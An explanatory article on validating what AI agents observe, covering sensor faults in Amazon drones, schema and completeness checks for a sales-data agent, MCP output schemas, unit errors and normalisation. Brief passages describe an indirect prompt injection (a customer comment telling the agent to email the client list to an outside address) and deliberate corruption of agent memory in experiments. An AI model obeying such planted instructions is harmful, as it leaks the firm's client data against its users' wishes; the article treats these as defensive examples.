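# Input validation and quality gates for what AI agents observe: covariate shift, bad data and adversarial inputs

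## What an agent observes and where checks are placed

Input validation for AI agents means checking what an agent observes before it acts on it. An AI agent, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that searches databases and sends email for someone, repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Some of that information will be bad. Sensors fail, files arrive incomplete, conditions drift away from those in the training data, and people sometimes plant false or hostile material. If the agent acts on a bad observation, the action may be hard to undo even if a correct observation arrives a moment later.

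A percept, or observation, is the input an agent receives at one step, such as a sensor reading, a camera frame, a web page or the reply from a software tool. *Agents and Environments*, part of an AI textbook on artint.info, describes a basic cycle in which sensors convert stimuli into percepts, a controller receives the percepts and sends commands, and actuators turn the commands into actions. Language-model agents run much the same loop in text, and *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) writes it out formally. At step t, the model reads its context, which holds its instructions, the question and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a thought and an action, the environment returns an observation, and all three are added to the context for step t + 1. A wrong tool result from step 3 is therefore still in the input at step 30 unless something removes it.

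A gate is a check that accepts an observation, repairs it, rejects it or passes it to someone else before the agent acts on it.

### A drone and a sales assistant

A delivery drone, for example, has to know its height above the ground. A lidar gives one estimate by timing laser pulses that bounce off the surface below. A barometer gives another, and a neural network computes a third from the images of a downward-facing camera. The flight software stops the motors when it classifies the drone as landed.

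On December 16, 2024, bad altitude data destroyed two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones at a test range in Oregon. Faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as landed, and they cut power to their own propellers within minutes of each other, one at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The cause of the faulty readings is less clear. Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause only as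 an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

A manager at a retailer asks a language-model agent why sales fell in one region last month. The agent queries the sales database, opens a spreadsheet of targets, reads some customer comments and writes a summary, which it can also email to the regional heads. If the agent makes a mistake, the firm may cut a product that was selling well.

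### The path from source to action

An observation passes through several stages before it leads to an action, and engineers can put a gate at any of them. It starts at a source, such as a lidar or a sales database. A parser turns the raw data into named values, preprocessing rescales or smooths them, and a model uses them to compute an estimate or a decision. The agent then acts on the result.

A gate at the source can verify that the data came from the expected device or database. A gate at the parser can compare the values with a schema, a written description of the fields, types and allowed values that an input must have. One placed after preprocessing can measure how far the input lies from the training data. One placed after the model has run can also use the model's confidence or its internal activity. A gate just before the action can require more evidence if the action is irreversible.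 Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a check of this last kind. One of Bloomberg's sources said that its navigation system confirmed a landing if two of three sensors agreed: the lidar and two metal prongs that the ground pushed in at touchdown. The MK30 has no prongs. Amazon says it has found ways to replicate the prongs and disputes that they would have prevented the crashes.

The best place for a check depends on the fault. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three gates built around a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Before the network ran, a position gate compared the aircraft's location and attitude with the permitted range for a landing, and an image gate compared four simple properties of the picture, such as brightness and saturation, with those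 of the training images. After the network ran, a network gate checked for unusual values in the layer just before the output.

The team then corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network got 82% of them wrong. The network gate caught about 6% of those errors, which is unsurprising, since the noise disturbed the values that the gate relied on. The image gate caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18% that the network got right. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network got 39% of images wrong, and each gate caught only about 16% of those errors.

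The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that only the internal representation lacks an established monitor. This gap matters because an image can look valid and the network can return a confident number even when the internal features its answers normally depend on are absent.

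### Four ways an observation can be bad

Some observations are malformed, meaning they break the expected format. Others have the right format but false content. Some are true but unlike anything in the training data, so the model's answer may be unreliable. Others are adversarial inputs, which someone designed to make the system err.

| | Delivery drone | Sales-data agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The lidar message arrives without its height field | The revenue column holds the text "n/a" where a number belongs |
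| Well formed but wrong | The lidar reports 0.1 m while the drone hovers at 66 m | A faulty query counts every order twice |
| Correct but unlike the training data | The camera shows a snow-covered field, and the network learned only from summer images | A promotion brings ten times the usual orders, all of them real |
| Deliberately constructed | Someone paints a pattern on the landing pad that makes the network misjudge the height | A customer comment tells the agent to email the client list to an outside address |

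The customer comment is an indirect prompt injection: instructions placed in content that a language-model agent reads while doing a task for someone else.

A parser with a good schema stops malformed inputs but few other bad ones. For example, a height of 0.1 m is an ordinary value for a drone and looks suspicious only when compared with the barometer reading or with the height recorded half a second earlier. Amazon has described a fault of this sort in its drones, in which dust sometimes interfered with an altitude sensor and could, in extremely rare cases, have caused an inaccurate reading of the drone's position relative to the ground.

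The snow-covered field is a different problem because the observation is accurate. The network may even handle it correctly. Dario and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, since models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. They count adversarial images among the familiar-looking inputs that cause errors, because the alterations can be too small for a person to see. An attacker can also keep adjusting an input until it passes a particular gate, so a gate's catch rate on accidental faults such as dust is poor evidence of how well it catches attacks.

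### When the whole distribution moves

One snowy field is a single out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike those in the training data by some stated measure. If winter comes and most fields are white, the distribution of inputs has changed. Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. Training data then has a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

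Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, p(x), while the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y|x), stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Whether accuracy falls depends on how well the model learned p(y|x) for the inputs that are now more common.

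In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. Suppose 1% of a retailer's orders are fraudulent, and 80% of fraudulent orders and 10% of honest ones go to a new address. An order to a new address then has about a 7% chance of being fraudulent. If fraud rises to 5% of orders, and new addresses remain as common as before within each group, that chance rises to about 30%. A model that learned the old probability will then give these orders risk scores that are far too low.

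The remaining case is concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspapers that may receive the same articles but count different ones as local news, depending on where each paper is. A gate that examines only the inputs cannot detect this shift, so someone has to supply correct answers for recent cases.

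A fault can fit more than one category. Hodge and colleagues give, as one cause of covariate shift, a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. But a mix-up of units also changes what a number means, so p(y|x) changes too. If a lidar switches from metres to feet, a reading of 60 means about 18 metres instead of 60.

### False accepts, false rejects and the base rate

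A gate can fail by letting a bad observation through (a false accept) or by blocking a good one (a false reject). After any rejection, the agent needs a fallback to use in place of the observation. It can reuse the last good value, ask again, stop, or call a human.

The runway network of Dario and colleagues made errors on about 20% of 2,212 uncorrupted test images. With all three gates in series, the system rejected roughly half of the error-causing images and accepted the other half. It also rejected 31% of the whole set even though the network had read those images correctly, so only about one rejection in four was warranted. These figures depend on the team's definition of a bad image as one the network got wrong. Under that definition, rejecting a strange image that the network had read correctly counted as a false reject.

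In that test a fifth of the inputs caused errors. Most agents see far fewer bad inputs, and that makes a gate's alarms less trustworthy than its error rates suggest. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and that a gate catches 95% of bad inputs and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 inputs it flags on average 0.95 bad ones and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 good ones, about 21 in all. The share of flagged inputs that are really bad is

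0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 0.045

or fewer than 1 in 20. Better detection of bad inputs hardly helps: a gate that caught every one of them would raise the share only to 4.8%. The lever is the false-reject rate, which would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before even half of the flagged inputs were bad.

In computer security, Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that an intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates on the order of 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. The paper advises against tightening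 the detector much further, since it would then miss real attacks, and favors having human analysts sort through the alerts. That works in a security office, but a drone taking ten height readings a second would, at a 2% false-alarm rate, reject a good reading about every five seconds, and no analyst could review the rejections in time.

### Why agents are harder to protect than classifiers

An agent's small errors can compound, partly because its actions influence what it observes next. This differs from a program that labels photographs one at a time, where a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) gives the example of a wrong retrieval at one step that leads the agent to invoke the wrong skill at the next.

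The other reason is that an error that enters memory becomes part of the evidence for later decisions. The *Review* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that an agent has direct access only to what it has remembered and what it has just observed. If the sales agent's faulty query reports March revenue as $1,000,000 instead of $500,000, April's correct figure of $520,000 looks like a 48% fall, when sales rose by 4%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this pattern in database work, where later stages treat earlier results as ground truth and the system becomes more confident as its errors grow.

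Zhu and colleagues traced one such failure in a web-research agent. On its fifth turn, the agent misidentified a company in a chain of clues as Coca-Cola, when the answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods. It then spent more than thirty turns searching for a nonexistent song and gave up on turn 47. They also altered entries in an agent's memory by hand to see when the agent would notice. When they corrupted the plan right after planning, before the agent had gathered any evidence, it adopted the altered plan without objection. It often caught a corrupted fact in the middle of a task, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. Once the agent had cleared its context and kept only its notes, it never recovered from a corrupted fact, evidently because it had discarded the only material that could have contradicted the note. The study was qualitative and gives no rates.

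Errors stored in an agent's memory can also affect later tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers added noise to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a language-model driving agent, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that stored only records of past tasks with agents that also stored lessons drawn from those records. Adding the lessons lowered the success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, though some of the gaps were small. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a faulty lesson shapes the agent's next actions, the records of those actions go into memory, and the agent derives the same faulty lesson from them again. Deleting the original lesson does not correct the records it influenced.

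## Schema, type, range and completeness checks

The simplest gates compare an observation with written rules about what it should contain. They are ordinary code without a model, and they always give the same result for the same input. Each check relies on the ones before it, so the order matters.

The first check is whether the input parses. A parser should read the whole input before the agent uses any of it, because an agent that starts on the first rows of a file may act on them before the parser reaches a broken one. Parsing detects truncated input more reliably in some formats than in others. JSON, a text format that many tools use for their replies, closes every list and object with a bracket, so a reply that stops early fails to parse. CSV, a plain-text table with one row per line, has no closing mark. If the connection drops at the end of a line, the table is shorter but still valid.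 If it drops inside the last number, 12450 may become 124.

The gate then checks that every required field is present, that each value has the right type, and that values from a fixed list, such as region names, are on the list. It should check ranges only after this, because a range check can let values of the wrong type through. In JavaScript, for example, "n/a" > 100000 is false, so a rule that rejects revenue above 100,000 accepts the text "n/a". The drone's software can have a similar problem with NaN ("not a number"), the value that floating-point arithmetic produces for 0/0. Most languages class NaN as a number, so it passes a type check, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. NaN therefore passes a rule that rejects heights below 0 m or above 120 m, but fails one that accepts only heights from 0 to 120 m.

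Some errors show up only when the gate compares fields, such as an end date before the start date or store revenues that don't add up to the region's total. Units are harder to check because a bare number doesn't include one, so the sender has to put the unit in the field's name (height_m, for example) or in a separate field.

Freshness is measured by age, which is the current time minus the time of measurement. If a drone is descending at 3 m/s, a height reading half a second old is 1.5 m too high. The timestamp has to record when the sensor took the reading or the database computed the figure. If the gate uses arrival time instead, a stored copy of last week's sales looks new.

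Completeness checks test whether all the data arrived. The sender can state how many rows there are, set a flag when more pages remain to fetch, or attach a checksum, a short number computed from every byte. The receiver recomputes the checksum, which will almost certainly differ if a row was lost. A checksum can reveal damage in transit, but it can't reveal that a query left out half the stores, because the sender computed it from the incomplete data. An ordinary checksum also doesn't stop an attacker who can replace both the data and the checksum.

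### One schema and three results

Suppose the sales agent calls a tool that returns one row per store for a given region and month. The northern region has 40 stores, and each normally takes between $5,000 and $30,000 a month. This schema is in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing JSON data:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["region", "month", "currency", "as_of",
               "total_rows", "has_more", "rows"],
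  "properties": {
    "region":     { "enum": ["north", "south", "east", "west"] },
    "month":      { "type": "string",
                    "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])$" },
    "currency":   { "const": "USD" },
    "as_of":      { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
    "total_rows": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
    "has_more":   { "type": "boolean" },
    "rows": {
      "type": "array",
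      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["store", "units", "revenue"],
        "properties": {
          "store":   { "type": "string" },
          "units":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
          "revenue": { "type": "number",
                       "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100000 }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

In the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, validators treat "format" as a label by default, so a field declared as a date and time would accept the text "yesterday" unless engineers turn on format checking.

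In the first result, store N-07 has "n/a" as its revenue. The reply parses because "n/a" is valid text, but it fails the type check. If a gate repaired it by writing 0, the row would pass every later check, but the region's total would be too low. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, write that engineers commonly replace missing values with valid ones to keep a pipeline running, so the checks that should find the gaps miss them.

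In the second result, N-07 has a revenue of 1,240,000 because the tool returned the store's $12,400 in cents. The gate rejects this value because it exceeds the maximum. The range check would miss the same error if the wrong value were still within range. For example, if a store opened on the last day of the month and took in $900, the tool would return 90,000. That value would pass, and the agent would mistake the store for the best in the region.

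The third result is for April. It has the right fields, and every value is valid, but it contains only 20 of the 40 stores. It reports total_rows as 40 and has_more as true. The schema accepts it, since 40 is a valid integer and "true" is a valid flag. JSON Schema can set a minimum length for a list but has no keyword for comparing that length with a number in another field, so the engineers must add a line of their own code:

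accept as complete only if has_more is false and the number of rows equals total_rows

Without that line, the agent has to notice the gap itself. If the 20 stores took $270,000, April looks 46% worse than March's $500,000, although the full figure of $520,000 is 4% better. The count can also be wrong. A tool that counts the rows after cutting some off will report 20, which matches the number of rows the agent received. The firm's own list of open stores would still show that 20 are missing.

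### Learning the rules from data

Writing a schema by hand is tedious when the data has hundreds of fields, so Google's system drafts one from the data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day.

The paper's main example comes from a real outage, which Colyer retells in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. A program that fetched one input for a model began failing on some requests and returning the error code −1. The input was supposed to be an integer, as −1 is, so nothing looked wrong. The company retrained the model daily on the previous day's live data, and the model soon learned to treat −1 as normal. Its predictions got worse for the affected part of the data, and the team running the model could not see the code that caused the problem.

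To build a schema, the system computes statistics on a batch of data and proposes rules, such as which fields must be present and which values each may take. Engineers correct the draft and keep it under version control. If a later batch contains a value not in the schema, the system raises an alert and suggests adding it. Someone has to decide whether to accept the suggestion, because the value may be a new product or a misspelling. Review matters most for the first draft, since a schema inferred from faulty data will allow the faulty values.

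The system also compares the data used for training with the data the model receives in live use, known as serving data. It matches individual records from the two sets to find fields whose values differ. A count of clicks so far, for instance, may have grown between the two readings. It also compares how common each value is. Google's teams found the standard statistical distances hard to interpret and didn't know where to set the alarm, so the developers chose the largest change in any one value's share:

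d(p, q) = max over v of |p(v) − q(v)|

Suppose a field is 0 in 70% of training examples, 1 in 20% and 2 in 10%. A fault turns 4% of the live values into −1, and the shares of 0, 1 and 2 fall to 67.2%, 19.2% and 9.6%. The largest change is 4 percentage points, at −1. With a limit of 1 point, the system raises an alarm and reports −1 as the value to investigate. A fault that affected only 0.5% of examples would stay under the limit. Once the faulty live data becomes the next day's training data, both sets contain −1 and the difference disappears.

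A third component tests the training code by running it on artificial data that fits the schema. For example, if the code takes the logarithm of a field that the schema describes only as an integer, a zero or negative number will reveal that the code assumes positive values. About 6% of these test runs found an error, either in the code or in a schema that was too loose.

Colyer reports that more than 700 machine-learning pipelines used the system. Teams usually needed few schema edits, and over a 30-day period they fixed most of the anomalies it reported. These fixes are good evidence that the alarms were worth reading, but they provide little evidence about false accepts, because nobody counted the bad batches that passed.

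At Amazon, engineers write more of the rules themselves. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, call them "unit tests" for data, after the small tests that programmers write for code. In their example, a video service requires every log entry to have a customer ID and a title, and every viewing to start before it ends. The system checks each rule by measuring the whole table. In a sample report, the rule that priority must be "hi" or "lo" fails because only 83.3% of rows comply. Engineers can set a threshold below 100% for columns where some gaps are normal.

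Rules can also use the table's history. In the video example, the system issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error if it is more than four. A check like this would catch many partially delivered files even when the sender supplies no row count.

For tables that keep growing, the system measures both the new batch and the whole. Suppose a table has 1,000,000 rows and 990,000 of them have a price. A batch of 10,000 arrives with only 5,000 prices. The completeness of the whole table is then

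(990,000 + 5,000) / (1,000,000 + 10,000) ≈ 98.5%

down from 99%, a drop that few people would notice. The batch alone stands at 50%.

Amazon's system can also suggest rules. If a column has missing values, the system estimates the true share of values present from a sample and proposes the lower end of the confidence interval as the minimum. If 950 of 1,000 sampled values are present, the proposed minimum with a 95% interval is about 93.6%. Schelter and colleagues leave the final choice to the user because a pattern in the sample may not hold for future data.

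Both systems check the form and statistics of data. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product listed as blue, which no list of allowed values will catch because "blue" is a valid color. Biessmann and colleagues point out that many inputs may have no effect on a model's predictions, so a change in one of them can set off an irrelevant alarm.

### What agent tool protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for a language-model application, the client, to find and call tools that run on servers. Every tool must declare a schema for its arguments and may declare one for its results, called outputSchema. Under the specification of July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a server that declares an output schema must return structured results that match it. The client should validate these results but is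 not required to.

Each result carries a field called resultType, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires clients to treat unrecognized values as invalid. The value "complete" means the request succeeded and the result holds the final content, but rows can still be missing. For example, a tool that caps all queries at 200 rows can report "complete". *DADL* (2026) notes that the protocol leaves each server to divide long results into pages.

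Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new required field that tells clients how long they may reuse a stored reply, but the field applies to lists of tools and to documents that a client reads, not to the results of tool calls. A sales tool's developer has to add fields such as `as_of`, `total_rows` and `has_more` to show whether a result is current and complete. If a connection breaks in the middle of a reply, the protocol has the client discard that reply and send a new request, so the client never resumes from half a message. Repeating a database query is harmless, but repeating a request to send an email may send it twice.

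Few tools declare the structure of their results. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. All had an input schema, but only 234 (about 13%) had an output schema. For the rest, a client has no declared structure to check results against. The schemas that do exist are usually well formed. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official registry and got 195 of them to start. None of the 2,766 tools they offered had a fatal error in its schema.

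Afsar checked the tools' declarations but did not call the tools, and a tool with a sound schema can still return a bad result. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a note-keeping server whose reply lacked required fields and had a badly formatted date. The call failed with a schema mismatch error, as it should. The taxonomy also has a category for results that satisfy the schema but break something later, such as a permitted empty value that reaches code written only for non-empty values.

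### A valid number in the wrong unit

The MCP specification's sample output schema for a weather tool gives the temperature field the type "number" and the description "Temperature in celsius". A validator checks the type but not the description. Another example on the same page gives the weather in New York as 72°F. If a server put that 72 into the temperature field, it would pass validation, and the agent would read it as 72°C.

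An error of this kind contributed to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, which disappeared as it entered orbit around Mars on September 23, 1999. On the way there, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, the flywheels that control which way it points. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

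A type check would have passed these values, and a range check might have too. Suppose firings normally gave 2 to 20 newton-seconds and engineers had set the limits to match. A push of 10 newton-seconds would have appeared in the file as 2.25, which is within the range. The team did notice format errors, which kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of receiving correctly formatted files, the navigators could see that the numbers were too small, but they learned the cause only on September 29, six days after the spacecraft disappeared. Most of the push was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so their tracking could not measure it directly, and the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as they had expected.

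The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. An hour before arrival, their estimate had fallen to 110 km, and the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive was 80 km. A later estimate with the units corrected was 57 km.

A required unit field in the file would have helped only if the software had filled in the unit it actually used. The specification already named the right unit, and the program did not follow it. NASA's board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Running a firing of known strength through the whole chain could have exposed the error. The spacecraft had also been computing the same velocity changes on board, in metric units, and sending them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered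 the problem.

### Strict and tolerant parsing

Engineers disagree about how strict a parser should be. In 1980 Jon Postel, an architect of the early internet, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Much of the internet followed that advice, which let programs written by strangers work together despite small mistakes.

The main argument for lenient checks is that they keep pipelines running. Biessmann and colleagues describe engineers who store numbers as text because a text column accepts any value, so nothing breaks. A stopped pipeline costs money immediately and someone has to fix it that night, whereas the harm from loose data types comes later and is hard to measure. A strict check can also do more harm than the fault it catches, as happened at Cloudflare in November 2025, when an oversized file exceeded a limit in its software and caused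 a worldwide outage.

But a tolerant parser has to guess, usually without reporting it. Spreadsheets that convert text to dates will turn the gene name SEPT2 into September 2. Biessmann and colleagues cite a study that found such conversion errors in about a fifth of papers in leading genomics journals. A strict importer would have interrupted the researcher with an error, and the researcher could have fixed the column in a minute.

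Accepting ambiguous input also helps attackers, because two programs may interpret it differently. Suppose a message contains the field "recipient" twice, first with a manager's address and then with an outsider's. Many JSON parsers keep the last value, while others keep the first. If the gate reads the first address and the mail program reads the last, the gate approves a message to the manager, but the mail program sends it to the outsider. A parser that rejects duplicate fields prevents this.

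Loose checks on what an agent sends to a tool carry a similar risk. Shi and colleagues describe an MCP tool that converted web pages to plain text and checked only that the address was not empty, so an attacker could steer an agent into requesting pages from the server's own internal network. The maintainers later limited the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that there were still ways around the filter.

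Strict validation makes a format harder to change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to require structured results to be JSON objects and now allows any JSON value, including a plain list. Older clients may reject a list, so the proposal for the change on the MCP site requires servers that return values other than objects to send a text copy as well. The output schema covers only the structured version, so a client can validate that version and then give the model the text copy, which it hasn't checked.

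Most systems mix the two approaches. MCP clients must reject an unknown resultType but must treat a missing one as "complete", because older servers don't send the field. If a validator can't resolve a schema's reference to rules stored elsewhere, the MCP specification recommends rejecting the schema instead of letting everything through. It also recommends limiting schema size or validation time, since an attacker could write a schema complex enough to tie up the client during validation.

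The sales agent's gate can reasonably be strict about any field that enters a calculation and tolerant about the rest. A revenue figure of the wrong type should stop the analysis. A field that isn't in the schema doesn't need to stop it, but the gate should record the field and remove it before the model sees it, because it is an easy place to hide text. JSON Schema accepts extra fields by default, so the schema above would let one through. Removing extra fields doesn't protect against malicious text in the customer comments, which the agent is supposed to read. A comment that tells the agent to email out the client list would pass the type check because it is a valid string.

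## Normalisation and preprocessing

After an input passes the schema checks, software usually rescales it before a neural network uses it. The standard method subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, both computed from earlier data:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardising an input x gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. Many systems then clip the z-score, replacing any value above a limit c with c and any value below −c with −c. Both steps affect what later gates can detect, although neither is itself a gate, because neither rejects anything.

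### Why learned controllers need it

Suppose the drone's controller is a neural network that receives air pressure in pascals and vertical speed in metres per second. Pressure near the ground is about 101,000 Pa, and a 10 m climb lowers it by only about 120 Pa, or 0.1%. Vertical speed stays between −3 and 3 m/s. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so at the start of training, when the weights are of similar size, pressure affects the sum far more than speed does. The weight on pressure also receives much larger corrections during training, because each correction is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If pressure has a standard deviation of 400 Pa, normalisation turns the 10 m climb into a change of 0.3, which is on the same scale as the changes in speed.

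For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. The agents learned by trial and error from rewards. Normalising their observations was crucial for good performance on every robot except the one-legged Hopper. The researchers found little evidence that clipping them, by default at 10 standard deviations, helped, but thought it might be worth using where a simulator could produce extreme values.

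More recent measurements also show a benefit, though the size varies by task. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, tested an agent on 28 simulated control tasks. Its mean score was 593 without normalisation and 713 when observations were normalised using the mean and standard deviation of all past observations. A version that gave more weight to recent observations scored 744. On a separate set of five tasks, the first method scored higher than the second, but both still beat no normalisation.

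It is unclear how quickly the statistics should change during training. *SimBa* (2024) compared running statistics with statistics fixed after the first 5,000 steps. Only the running statistics performed as well as those computed in advance from expert data. That makes sense for a robot learning to walk, whose first few thousand observations may come mostly from falling over. But favouring recent samples did poorly in preliminary tests for *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024). Liu and colleagues' method does favour recent samples, but it leaves out episodes with abnormally low rewards so that a few bad runs don't distort the averages.

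### A temperature in the wrong unit

Suppose the drone also measures air temperature. In the training data the mean was 20 °C and the standard deviation 5 °C, and the software clips z-scores at 10. After an update, the sensor starts reporting in Fahrenheit. On a 20 °C day it reports 68, and the software computes

z = (68 − 20) / 5 = 9.6

This value is below the limit, so it reaches the controller unchanged. It corresponds to 68 °C, hotter than any air temperature recorded on Earth, and the controller's response is hard to predict because the training data contained nothing similar.

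A reading of 70 gives a z-score of 10. A reading of 200 gives 36, which clipping reduces to 10. Clipping protects the network from a very large number, but a check that runs afterwards can't distinguish a plausible Fahrenheit temperature from a broken sensor. The software should therefore keep the raw reading and record whenever it clips a value.

Engineers can use the z-score as a gate by setting a tighter limit and applying it before clipping. With a limit of 4, the gate would reject the reading of 68. If temperatures followed a normal distribution, it would also reject about 1 good reading in 16,000. In real weather, however, extreme readings cluster. During a heat wave at 41 °C, the z-score is 4.2, so the gate would reject correct readings all afternoon.

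Suppose the operator's software collects a day's readings from the whole fleet and normalises them by their own mean and standard deviation. If every sensor reports in Fahrenheit, a mean of 20 °C becomes 68 and a standard deviation of 5 °C becomes 9. A reading of 77 °F then gives (77 − 68) / 9 = 1, the same z-score as the equivalent 25 °C. The conversion cancels out for every reading, so the normalised batch looks the same as it would in Celsius.

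The cancellation helps here, because the network gets the inputs it would have had without the fault. But the same arithmetic cancels real changes. If a heat wave raises every reading by 15 °C, the z-scores are the same as on a mild day. Hot air is thinner and gives the propellers less lift, but the controller no longer has the information it needs to compensate.

### Frozen and updated statistics

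Once an agent is in use, engineers can freeze μ and σ at their training values or keep updating them. With frozen statistics, the Fahrenheit reading of 68 keeps its z-score of 9.6 until someone fixes the sensor. Updating the statistics can hide the fault very quickly.

A common way to update them is a moving average. For each new batch, the software computes the mean, b, and the mean of the squared values, q. It then updates two stored numbers, m and s:

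m ← βm + (1 − β)b

s ← βs + (1 − β)q

The current standard deviation is √(s − m²), where m is the running mean and s is the running mean square. Suppose β is 0.9, so each new batch has a weight of 10%. Before the fault, m is 20 and s is 20² + 5² = 425. The first Fahrenheit batch has a mean of 68 and a mean square of 68² + 9² = 4,705. It moves m to 24.8 and s to 853, which raises the standard deviation from 5 to about 15.4. A reading of 68 now has a z-score of only 2.8. After five Fahrenheit batches, its z-score is 1.2.

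After the first batch, the mean has moved only a tenth of the way. The z-score falls so much because mixing the two units triples the standard deviation. Statistics computed over the agent's whole history change more slowly. After a million readings in Celsius, a thousand in Fahrenheit would raise the mean by less than 0.05.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording units before normalising, and either fitting the normalisation statistics on training data or updating them by clear rules. An agent can also keep both sets, using updated statistics for its controller and frozen ones for its quality gate. The controller can then adjust to a new season while the gate still measures how far conditions have moved from those in training. Formal tests for such a shift also need a fixed reference.

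Poorly chosen normalisation statistics can also hide a shift during training. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes agents in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. If the second network normalises with statistics dominated by old actions, the normalisation can mask how much the new actions differ from the old ones, and the network's value estimates become inaccurate.

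### Adapting a network to new conditions

Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which normalises values between their internal layers. During training, each normalisation step uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. After training, it normally uses a fixed mean and variance from the training set. If new images are blurred or foggy, the internal values shift and the fixed mean no longer centres them.

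In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues replaced the network's frozen normalisation statistics with ones computed from the corrupted images, which needs no labels or retraining. They tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths to 50,000 photographs. With the frozen statistics, a standard ResNet-50 network classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly. Its accuracy rose to 50.7% when the new statistics came from all the images with the same corruption and strength, and to 48.6% when they came from only eight images at a time.

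Small batches give unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues blended them with the training statistics. For a batch of n images, the mean was

μ = [N / (N + n)] μ_train + [n / (N + n)] μ_batch

and they combined the variances in the same way. N sets how much weight the training data gets. With N = 16 and a batch of eight, the training mean counts for two thirds. Without any blending, the network needed about eight images before adaptation beat leaving it alone. With N = 16, even one image helped.

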